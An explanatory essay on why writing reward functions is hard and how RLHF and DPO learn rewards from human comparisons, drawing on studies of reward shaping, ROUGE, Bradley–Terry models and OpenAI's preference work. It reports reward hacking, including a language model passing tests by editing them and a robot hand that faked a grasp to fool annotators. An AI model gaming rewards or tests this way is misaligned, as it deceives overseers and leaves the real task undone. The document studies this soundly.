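# Specifying Rewards or Collecting Preferences: Where the Difficulty Lies in Training Language Models

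## Why is it hard to write a reward function?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes a prompt and whatever it has written so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one at random according to those probabilities, and repeats until the answer is complete. The product of the chosen tokens' probabilities is the probability of the whole answer y to the prompt x, written π(y | x). Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving scores. Its researchers call a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions a policy. A language model is a policy that assigns probabilities to answers, much as a robot's policy assigns them to movements.

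Developers first train a model to predict existing text, which makes it fluent and well informed but gives it no particular tendency to be useful. So they train it further, and at that point somebody has to settle what counts as a good answer. In reinforcement learning the settling takes the form of a reward function, a rule r(x, y) that gives each answer a number. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average reward:

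J(π) = E[r(x, y)], where y is an answer from the policy π.

*Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary* (Zhang, Merck and colleagues, 2019) applies this procedure to a program that summarises radiology reports. The model samples a summary, and the reward function scores it. The training software then subtracts a baseline, which here is the score of the summary the model produces when it always picks the most probable next word. The software adjusts the model slightly to make the sampled summary more probable if the difference is positive and less probable if it is negative, so the designer's intentions affect training only through that difference.

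Someone can write a rule that computes the reward, or people can choose between pairs of answers and a second model, the reward model, can learn from those choices to score any answer. People often defend the second method by saying that good answers are easier to recognise than to define. This assumes that good answers are hard to define, and most of the direct evidence for that comes from robots, games and simulated cars, where people have been writing reward functions for decades.

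A reward function is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designers want. In 1998 researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute tried to teach a cycling agent to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but gave no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point, gaining reward on one part of each lap and losing none on the rest. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy without doing what the designer intended. It requires no cunning, since the agent circled because that policy earned more reward. A language model rewarded for passing software tests can do the equivalent by editing the tests.

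### Knowing the goal and writing it down

The cyclist's designers knew exactly what they wanted but struggled to express it as a reward function. Other designers have not yet worked out exactly what they want. These difficulties need to be distinguished because a method can reduce one without reducing the other.

In driving, it is hard both to decide what to want and to express it as a formula. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) explains that to score a journey, a designer must first identify everything that matters and find a way to measure it: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear, passenger comfort, and the effects on cyclists and the climate. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians will weigh these differently, and the weights may change from one region to the next. This difficulty in deciding what to want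 would remain even if the formula were easy to write. The designer must then combine everything into a single number.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how the second step can go wrong on its own. Suppose a safe drive earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. These rewards rank the outcomes correctly, but a car that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked. Most people would rather leave the car parked. To make parking the better choice, the penalty for a crash has to exceed 90; if the risk is one in a hundred, it has to exceed 990. Choosing the penalty means choosing how much danger to accept for a given amount of progress, and few people could state that tradeoff if asked. When Knox and colleagues checked the reward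 functions in 19 published papers on learned driving, most failed their tests for this kind of misplaced risk tolerance and for disagreement with ordinary human rankings of outcomes.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) begins with a survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They wrote one, trained a policy on it, looked at the behaviour and revised. Designers work this way because a reward given only for success is faithful to the task but sparse, and a learner that almost never succeeds gets almost nothing to learn from. They therefore add rewards for steps that seem to lead the right way, a practice known as reward shaping.

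Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people a task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid with some internal walls for 200 steps. Food is in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. On every step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function made up of just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

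The participants knew the goal, which translates directly into a reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 when it is. Every available algorithm could learn from this reward, but 97% of participants still shaped their rewards. The table shows this reward function alongside those of participants P25 and P23.

| State of the agent | The task itself | P25 | P23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
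| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

P25 explained the choice by ranking the states. Being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry was better than being only thirsty. This ranking is a reasonable description of how the agent is doing at a given moment, but the learning algorithm maximises the total reward over the whole run. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty on about nine steps in ten, and both hungry and thirsty on the tenth, so under P25's numbers it earns roughly 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.17 a step, indefinitely. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only about a 39% chance of getting there without becoming thirsty, and if it does become thirsty it must go back, losing 1 on every step. The best policy under P25's reward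 function is therefore to stay at the water and keep drinking. Under the plain translation, standing at the water earns nothing, so the agent has no reason to stay.

Like P25, most participants (83%) graded each state by how good it is to be in. Because rewards are summed over time, a positive grade for a state rewards the agent for staying there. Only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. One of them, P23, said it was a mistake to give a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would stay at the water to collect that reward instead of looking for food. Yet P23's own function gives a reward of 0.5 for that state, and it fails when food and water are in opposite corners.

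Booth and colleagues judged each submission by computing the best policy for its reward function and checking whether that policy did as well at the task as the best policy for the plain translation. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of the experts had written a reward function that failed to encode the task. Trial and error was poorly suited to catching this because the software repositioned the food and water for each new agent, and experts could miss the fault if they tested on an easy layout.

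It has another weakness. The same team trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, changing one setting at a time, such as the discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count. They then ranked the reward functions by how well the agents did at the actual task. The ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at 0.8 (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). A designer who keeps whatever worked has learned how a reward function performs with one learner, but perhaps not much about the reward function itself.

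These results may not generalize, since they come from one toy domain and 29 of the 30 experts were students, though all had studied or used reinforcement learning. The test was also strict, counting a function as a failure if it went wrong in any of the 12 possible layouts. Participants could win a bonus if their trained agent finished in the top ten, so some may have cared more about fast learning than about stating the task faithfully. However, the task was about as easy as reward specification gets, since it required only four numbers and the goal fits in one sentence.

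Later work has mostly confirmed the difficulty. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to pick the better of two ready-made reward functions for the same gridworld. From the formulas alone, they picked correctly 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than chance. When they also saw how closely each function agreed with a ranking of 12 example runs, they were right 93% of the time. This is encouraging for using preferences in place of formulas, but the ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it contained none of the errors a real judge would make. People also still favor shaping. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports that 10 of 11 participants in a user study with a simulated lunar lander settled on dense rewards over sparse ones.

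Language models can now write reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model drafts reward code, trains policies on it, inspects the results and revises the code. It describes the resulting rewards as typically far better than human-written ones. Two of its authors also rated the learned behaviour, though two raters make this a small study. On a benchmark of humanoid robots, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over three kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The task descriptions had mostly covered what to achieve and left out how, and drafting rewards faster did not supply those missing requirements.

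### Scoring text by word overlap

The best-known written formulas for scoring text compare an answer with a reference that a person wrote. BLEU, built for machine translation, measures the share of the answer's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also occur in the reference. It does this for runs of one to four words, takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score of answers shorter than the reference. ROUGE, the usual measure for summaries, has several versions. The common one, ROUGE-n, combines the share of the answer's n-grams that occur in the reference (precision) with the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the answer (recall), as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed.

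Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "pneumonia is not seen" when the reference is "pneumonia is seen". The model's four words include all three reference words, so precision is 3/4, recall is 1 and ROUGE-1 is 0.86. A true summary, "the scan shows pneumonia", shares only one word with the reference, so precision is 1/4, recall is 1/3 and ROUGE-1 is 0.29, about a third of the false summary's score. The false summary also scores higher on two-word sequences, because one of its three matches the reference and none of the true summary's do. The shares of matching sequences that BLEU uses therefore favour the false summary too. In a fuller example from Zhang and colleagues, a summary that denies a collapsed lung gets a ROUGE-L of 0.77, while one that correctly reports it gets 0.44.

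These formulas give every word equal weight, as *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) observes, even though a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Versions of ROUGE based only on recall may not penalise a summary for being too long, according to *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025), so a policy could raise its score by writing more. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that researchers still relied on ROUGE to test methods for detecting false answers, and that these methods looked much worse under a measure closer to human judgement.

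People can write a better formula when the subject is narrow enough. Zhang and colleagues used a program to extract from each summary whether specific chest X-ray findings were present or absent, and rewarded agreement with the radiologist's summary. On reports from Stanford's hospital, a measure of factual accuracy rose from 55.9 to 65.9, although training on ROUGE alone raised it to 63.2. The approach works because chest X-rays involve a limited set of facts that can be listed in advance. Nobody has such a list for a letter of condolence, or for advice to a tenant whose landlord will not fix the boiler, yet a person who reads two such answers can often say which is better.

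Preference-based training relies on people's ability to recognise the better of two answers. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis, distinguishes between methods that build a reward by hand from components and methods that learn it from human signals "instead of explicitly specifying it". The strong claim for comparisons is that they avoid the difficulty of writing a reward function altogether, because nobody has to define what makes an answer better. The rival claim is that they only move the difficulty, because someone must still decide what the people comparing answers should prefer and which answers to show them, and because the reward model trained on their choices is another proxy.

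## How do comparisons replace a written reward?

Preference-based training replaces the designer's reward formula with a model of people's choices. When people supply the comparisons, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI. The developer first trains a pretrained model to imitate example answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing with similar text. The developer then samples pairs of answers, collects comparisons, fits a reward model to those comparisons, and trains the policy to score well on the reward model.

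### From choices to scores

Suppose a tenant asks a model what to do about a landlord who will not fix the boiler. The model gives two answers, one suggesting a dated letter to the landlord and the other suggesting withholding the rent. An annotator picks the first. The record added to the training data contains the prompt x, the chosen answer y_c and the rejected answer y_r, but no score or reason for the choice.

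To get scores out of such records, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Under this model every answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Chess rating systems similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. People's choices may not follow such a formula.

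The reward model is usually a copy of the imitation-trained language model with a small extra layer, which turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. Fitting it means adjusting its parameters until its scores predict the annotators' choices well. The loss for one comparison, which training tries to lower, is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)).

Suppose the reward model currently gives the letter 1.2 and the rent strike 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the letter is σ(0.8) = 0.69. The annotator did prefer it, so the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. Had the annotator chosen the rent strike, the loss would have been −log 0.31 = 1.17, and the correction to the scores would have been more than twice as large. Training repeats this over all the comparisons. Developers hope the reward model learns what the chosen answers have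 in common and can then score answers that no annotator has read.

Only the gap between scores affects the loss. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same prediction, so a score means little on its own. Disagreement among annotators determines the size of the gap. If 69 out of 100 annotators prefer the letter, the average loss is lowest when the gap is 0.8. If all 100 prefer it, a wider gap always gives a lower loss, so the choices show which answer is better but not by how much.

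### Paying to move away from the starting model

With a reward model in hand, the developer can go back to ordinary reinforcement learning, as with the radiology summaries, except that the scores now come from the reward model. The objective has one extra term:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

Both averages are taken over prompts and over answers from the policy π. The reference policy π_ref is the model as it was before this stage. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and the whole term is called the KL penalty. In practice, the software calculates a penalty for each sampled answer and subtracts it from that answer's score. If the policy now makes an answer four times as probable as the reference policy did, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 4,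 or about 0.14.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalizing the policy when it moves away from the reference model. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, since a learned score can be badly wrong on other kinds. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

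The best policy for this objective has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula shows what β does. If the starting model was equally likely to suggest the letter and the rent strike, the best policy favours the letter by exp(0.8/β) to one. At β = 1 that is 2.2 to one, the same odds as among the annotators. At β = 0.1 it is nearly 3,000 to one. The same comparisons can therefore lead to a model that sometimes suggests withholding the rent, as nearly a third of annotators would like, or to one that practically never does. The annotators have no say in this, because the developer picks β.

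### Training on the comparisons directly

Running this procedure is cumbersome. The software has to keep several large models in memory and sample fresh answers throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model by turning the formula for the best policy around. Solved for the reward, it reads

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is impractical to compute, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the policy under training, π, in place of π* gives a loss that contains no reward model at all:

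L = −log σ( β log[π(y_c | x)/π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log[π(y_r | x)/π_ref(y_r | x)] ).

This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Its loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, except that an answer's score is β times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy has made it. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the rejected answer has the higher score. In tests on models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat the usual reinforcement learning on summarisation and short dialogue.

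A weakness of DPO is that its loss can fall even as the model becomes less likely to give the answer people preferred. The loss depends on how much training changes the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Doubling the first probability and halving the second therefore gives the same loss as halving the first and cutting the second to an eighth, since the ratio grows fourfold either way. When both probabilities fall, the lost probability goes to other answers, possibly ones no annotator saw. Lambert describes this as a common pattern in DPO training, though its practical effect is unclear. Lambert also reports that reinforcement learning performed slightly better than DPO in several controlled studies. Developers still use DPO widely because it is much simpler to run.

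DPO keeps much of what goes into specifying a reward through comparisons. It still needs pairs of answers with one marked as better, it still relies on the Bradley–Terry model, and somebody still sets β. The marks no longer have to come from people. Lambert notes that most popular datasets for this kind of training now consist of answers judged by a strong language model. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025, the developers took all the chosen answers from a large model and all the rejected ones from a much smaller model of the same family, so the label on a pair follows from which model wrote which answer.

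### Robots, Atari and the hand that only seemed to grasp

The method predates its use on chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but cannot demonstrate it, such as moving a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape. Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted and learned from the reward model's current scores. The software showed a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and the person picked the better clip, called a tie or said they could not tell. The reward model trained on all the choices so far. Since a clip covers many steps, its score in the Bradley–Terry formula was the sum of the rewards predicted for those steps.

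The team also assumed a 10% chance that the person had picked at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. They trained several reward models on different samples of the data, averaged their scores, and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Christiano and colleagues tested this method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used to grade the result. On eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. They also repeated the training with comparisons that a program computed from the true reward. Human comparisons were typically somewhat less effective than these, and at worst half as efficient.

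On seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, the results were more uneven. Agents trained on computed comparisons matched or nearly matched those trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong, but never did on Space Invaders or Breakout. With human comparisons, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because a clip of a second or two from that game is hard to interpret. On the racing game Enduro, the agent did better with human comparisons than with the true reward. Passing a car is hard to do by accident, so an agent trained on the game's own reward rarely began to learn, while the annotators preferred any clip that showed progress towards passing one. They were shaping the reward, as the experts did with the hungry agent, and in this case the shaping helped.

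This is good evidence that a modest number of choices can convey most of the information in a reward function, but it has limits. Each result with human comparisons comes from a single run, and the hidden rewards on the robot tasks were simple formulas of positions, distances and speeds. Annotators also cannot express preferences about things a clip does not show, such as torque (the twisting force at a joint), so the team had removed a penalty for large torques from the robot tasks' rewards.

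The more interesting trials involved behaviour for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same work, compares this with a reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand. Their formula multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a weighted mix of height and other quantities, and it produced a clumsier backflip. This is a single example, and the researchers themselves made the comparisons and judged the outcome. Still, nearly anyone can tell a neat backflip from a messy one, even though few people could say offhand how much weight a reward function should give to height.

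Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. The early clips came from an agent that could barely play, so the reward model had learned only part of what mattered by the time the agent's behaviour changed. On-policy data, meaning comparisons of the current agent's behaviour, let people correct the reward model as the agent improves.

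The main reason for collecting comparisons instead of scores was that people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. But even when a program supplied perfect feedback on the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the true reward totals, probably because those totals varied so widely in size. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

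The most frequently cited failure is in OpenAI's post. A robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it seemed to the annotator to be holding it. The annotator picked those clips in good faith, the reward model learned to score them highly, and the robot did more of the same. This is reward hacking that exploits the limits of a person's eyesight instead of a flaw in a written formula. The researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene so that annotators could judge depth. Someone first had to notice that the robot was not grasping anything and work out why it looked as though it was.

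DeepMind (2017), the AI company whose researchers worked on the project with OpenAI's, announced that the method removed the need for people to specify a goal in advance. This strong claim fits the backflip reasonably well but fits the benchmark tasks less well, because the contractors who compared those clips had written instructions. The instructions for the one-legged robot were to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right and to use height as the tie-breaker. Those for a four-legged robot were to prefer the clip in which it stood upright. The four-legged robot's agent learned better from people than from computed comparisons, apparently because of that instruction.

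### The case for reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) turned the technique into a general research programme. They start from the premise that most useful work, from answering emails to running a business, has no score. The objective exists only in the user's intentions, and the user may understand it only implicitly. They propose training a reward model on the user's feedback to learn what to achieve, then using reinforcement learning to learn how to achieve it.

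Leike and colleagues base their proposal on two assumptions. One is that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough. Nobody can write down a rule that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, but programs learn the distinction well from labelled examples. They expect the same to hold for the fuzzy ideas behind what a user wants. Some intentions may have no precise formula, in which case learning is the only option.

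The other assumption is that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. If so, people can train a system to do things they could not do themselves. Leike and colleagues support the assumption with a class of mathematical puzzles whose solutions can be very hard to find but are quick to check, such as finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. The analogy is suggestive, but a trip that misses a point fails the check however it is presented, whereas a bad essay can look good to a judge, as the robot's grasp did. Leike and colleagues make an exception for a bare yes or no to a hard question, which is about as hard to judge as to produce, though they think the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

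Leike and colleagues describe practical benefits of keeping the reward model separate from the policy. People need to judge only a small share of what the agent does. When something goes wrong, developers can ask whether the reward model learned the wrong goal or the policy failed to pursue the right one. A person who judges results also doesn't have to know which of the agent's many actions produced them. Leike and colleagues note that people who assign numerical rewards directly tend to do it badly, giving shaped rewards that change with the agent's current performance.

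For tasks too large for people to judge unaided, Leike and colleagues suggest using systems trained this way to help with the judging. A user who wants a fantasy novel would otherwise have to read every draft, so other agents could summarise the plot, check the spelling and track the characters. This brings back some of the work of specification, because someone has to divide "a good novel" into parts. If the division leaves something out, the writing agent may do anything with the missing part. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that another agent could look for the gaps.

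They acknowledge several open problems, including the amount of feedback, a reward model's accuracy on behaviour unlike its training data, outcomes so bad that they must not happen even once, and reward hacking, which they call possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. They argue that a reward function that produces good behaviour must exist, since one could reward the agent whenever its whole history belongs to the set of acceptable histories. They leave open the practical question of whether a reward model can learn such a function from a feasible number of judgements. They also set aside whose preferences the system should follow and how to weigh one person's against another's. Those questions were half of the original difficulty of writing a reward by hand, as the example of driving showed.

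### Does a comparison carry enough information?

In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, learning from comparisons is only a little harder than learning from rewards, even though comparisons contain less information. Anyone who has the rewards for two answers can work out which is better, but can't recover the rewards from knowing only which is better.

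The proof builds an interface between the people and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which needs a numerical reward for each attempt at the task. The interface keeps track of every reward function that fits the comparisons so far. When the algorithm needs the reward for a new attempt, the interface checks whether these functions give roughly the same value. If they do, it returns that value without new comparisons. If they don't, people compare the attempt many times with one fixed baseline attempt. Applying the inverse of σ to the share of comparisons the new attempt wins gives its reward relative to the baseline. For example, a share of 69% means a reward 0.8 higher. The interface then discards the reward functions that don't fit these comparisons.

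With this interface, the algorithm needs no more attempts at the task than it would with the true reward. The number of human comparisons grows at most in proportion to

d² / (α² g²), up to logarithmic factors,

where d measures how complicated the possible reward functions are, g is the size of the reward errors that the algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of σ over the range of possible differences. None of these depends directly on how many attempts the algorithm makes, so people do not have to judge everything it tries.

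The most important assumption is that the choices come from a true reward function, with the probability of choosing one attempt over another depending only on the difference between their rewards. Wang and colleagues also assume that the true function is among the candidates, and that the curve linking reward differences to choice probabilities is known and never flat.

They use small examples to show why the curve matters. Suppose people always prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit those choices perfectly, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. Now the agent must choose between getting B for certain and an even chance of A or C. The gamble is worth −0.25 under the first set of rewards and +0.25 under the second, so people's choices do not determine whether the agent should take it. The parked car example raised the same problem, since ranking the outcomes correctly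 did not determine how much risk of a crash to accept. The learner can infer this from comparisons only through the pattern of people's disagreements, and only if it knows how disagreement relates to the size of the difference in reward.

Even a small error in the assumed curve can change which of two options ranks higher. In another of their examples, people prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 80% of the time and A to C 90.3% of the time. The logistic curve fits these figures with rewards of 0.847 for A, 0 for B and −1.386 for C. A slightly different curve fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble with a 61% chance of A and a 39% chance of C is then slightly worse than B under the logistic curve but slightly better than B under the second curve.

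The bound on human effort can also become very large. The slope of the logistic curve is 0.25 where two attempts are equally good, but only about 0.0066 where their rewards differ by 5. Because the bound scales with 1/α², that drop in slope multiplies the bound by about 1,400. When nearly everyone makes the same choice, it takes many judgements to measure how strong the preference is. Longer tasks allow larger differences in total reward, and Wang and colleagues list the resulting growth in comparisons as an open problem.

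If a person's choices don't reflect an underlying utility, there may be no best policy in the usual sense. A person can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores reproduces those preferences. For such cases, Wang and colleagues look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the example above, it would pick each option a third of the time. They show how to find such policies by treating the problem as a game between two players, but it is unknown whether the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

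The result answers one objection to comparisons by showing that, in principle, a learner that gets choices instead of numbers is not at a serious disadvantage. But the proof compares it with a learner that receives the correct reward, and 16 of the 30 experts in the Hungry Thirsty study failed to write one down. The proof also assumes that people's choices, averaged over enough repetitions, reflect the utility that the system should pursue. The annotator watching the robot hand would have picked the fake grasp every time, and repeating the comparison would only have made the reward model more confident that the fake grasp was better.

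## What must developers still specify?

Wang and colleagues assume in their proof that annotators choose according to the reward the developer has in mind. In practice, the developer has to arrange for that. In the example of the tenant with the broken boiler, somebody chose to include questions about housing law among the prompts, picked the model that wrote the two answers, hired the annotator, and wrote the annotation guidelines, which are instructions on what annotators should prefer. The guidelines may cover the case where the bolder answer is more useful but also riskier, or leave the annotator to decide. All of these decisions affect which answer gets the higher score.

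### Four tasks and a few lines of instructions

These decisions are easy to see in an early OpenAI project because the researchers published their instructions and described what went wrong. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a short book excerpt for 24 tokens, either in a positive mood or with vivid description. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles. Annotators picked the best of four answers at a time, so they didn't have to reread the prompt for every pair.

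The instructions for each task are only a few lines long. For the first task, annotators had to choose the "most positive and happy continuation", considering the moods of the characters and narrator and the mood the events implied. They had to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative and never choose it, however cheerful it was. For the description task, they considered only physical details, judging how many there were and how vivid they were. For summaries, they looked for text that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. They had to treat a summary as bad if it included information missing from the original or, for news, quotations that did not appear there word for word.

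Even "happy" needed a second rule that has little to do with happiness. The researchers also gave annotators about 50 of their own comparisons as examples for the style tasks, and they acknowledge that the written instructions therefore do not fully define the task.

The researchers set other parts of the specification themselves. The annotators judged only style, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. In a trial with an automatic sentiment score and no penalty, the model produced strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". The researchers also supplemented the reward learned from people with a hand-written rule, which gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation with no full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens.

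Training on human comparisons worked well on the style tasks. Annotators preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model's for 88% of excerpts on positivity and 86% on description. The researchers also trained a model on a ready-made proxy, a classifier that had learned from Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative. Annotators preferred the model trained on comparisons to this one for 77% of excerpts. This is evidence that training on people's preferences can work better than using a measure built for another purpose.

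But the annotators who judged the results came from the same company as those who supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues warn that such a test shows only that the model fits the annotators, not that the annotators rewarded the right thing. The samples suggest that the model learned a rather literal version of "positive and happy". In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, and the officer smiles at them in all three continuations sampled from the trained model.

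The annotators also disagreed a great deal. The table shows how often two people picked the same answer out of four.

| Who is choosing | Positive continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two annotators | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and an annotator | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

Even the researchers who had designed the tasks got only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Pairs of annotators got about a sixth of the way on continuations and a little over a quarter on summaries. Some of the disagreement must come from answers that were about equally good, since the same model generated all four.

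The way annotators learned the job may have added to the researchers' few lines of instructions. Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators, first taught each task to a few trusted people. It then took questions they agreed on, hid them among the real ones, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. Freelancers were therefore trying to match the trusted annotators' reading of the instructions.

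### The summaries that copied

The summarising tasks went wrong in a more instructive way. Models trained on 60,000 comparisons per task mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators preferred the models' summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Only a program that copied the first three sentences of the original beat the trained models, and annotators preferred its summaries 55% of the time for posts and 60% for articles.

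Ziegler and colleagues wanted models that summarise in their own words, but the models copied sentences instead. The first of their two explanations is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalise copying, so the reward model learned to score copied sentences highly because they were accurate.

This does not explain why annotators liked copied text so much better than human summaries, many of which were presumably accurate too. The second explanation is that annotators had found a shortcut, which was to look mainly for copying. Checking whether a sentence appears in the original is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is true. The table gives this explanation slight support. On summaries, annotators agreed with one another more often than with a researcher, as they would if they shared a rule that the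 researchers did not. The support is only slight because the summaries in those comparisons came from the model before training, which copied less.

The annotators had not broken any instruction. Under the guidelines as written, a copied sentence is accurate, adds nothing to the original, and usually makes sense on its own. Leaving out a line about originality did the same damage as leaving a term out of a reward function, as with the care robot that pressed too hard on its patient's arm. A programmer can read a reward function and notice that it has no term for originality, but here the fault lay partly in a document that the training software never used and partly in the habits of freelancers the researchers did not meet.

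An instruction to penalise copying would not have settled how many false statements fresher wording is worth. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind for accuracy, and the models that copied got 26 right on Reddit posts and 29 on news. The researchers also trained models that had first learned to imitate human summaries. These copied far less, but only 11 of their Reddit summaries and 20 of their news summaries were accurate, because they swapped names or joined parts of different sentences. Choosing between these results is the same kind of decision as setting the penalty for a crash, and if developers do not make it in the guidelines, each annotator makes it separately.

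Ziegler and colleagues note that an annotator may be able to tell whether a summary is accurate, grammatical or complete, but find it hard to choose among four summaries that each fail in a different way. They suggest asking annotators to describe what is wrong with a summary instead. Two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real.

A programming mistake showed how strongly a single guideline can affect a model. While reorganising the code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the reward model scored lowest. That would usually produce gibberish, but the same mistake also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model went on writing natural language. Because annotators had followed the rule to give sexually explicit text low ratings, the model soon wrote only such text, even when the prompt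 was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggest letting annotators stop training, much as workers at Toyota can pull a cord to stop the production line.

A programmer could just as easily reverse the sign of a handwritten reward. But here, a side rule about offensive text had come to determine which text scored lowest in a task that was supposed to be about happiness.

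### Helpfulness first, or truth first?

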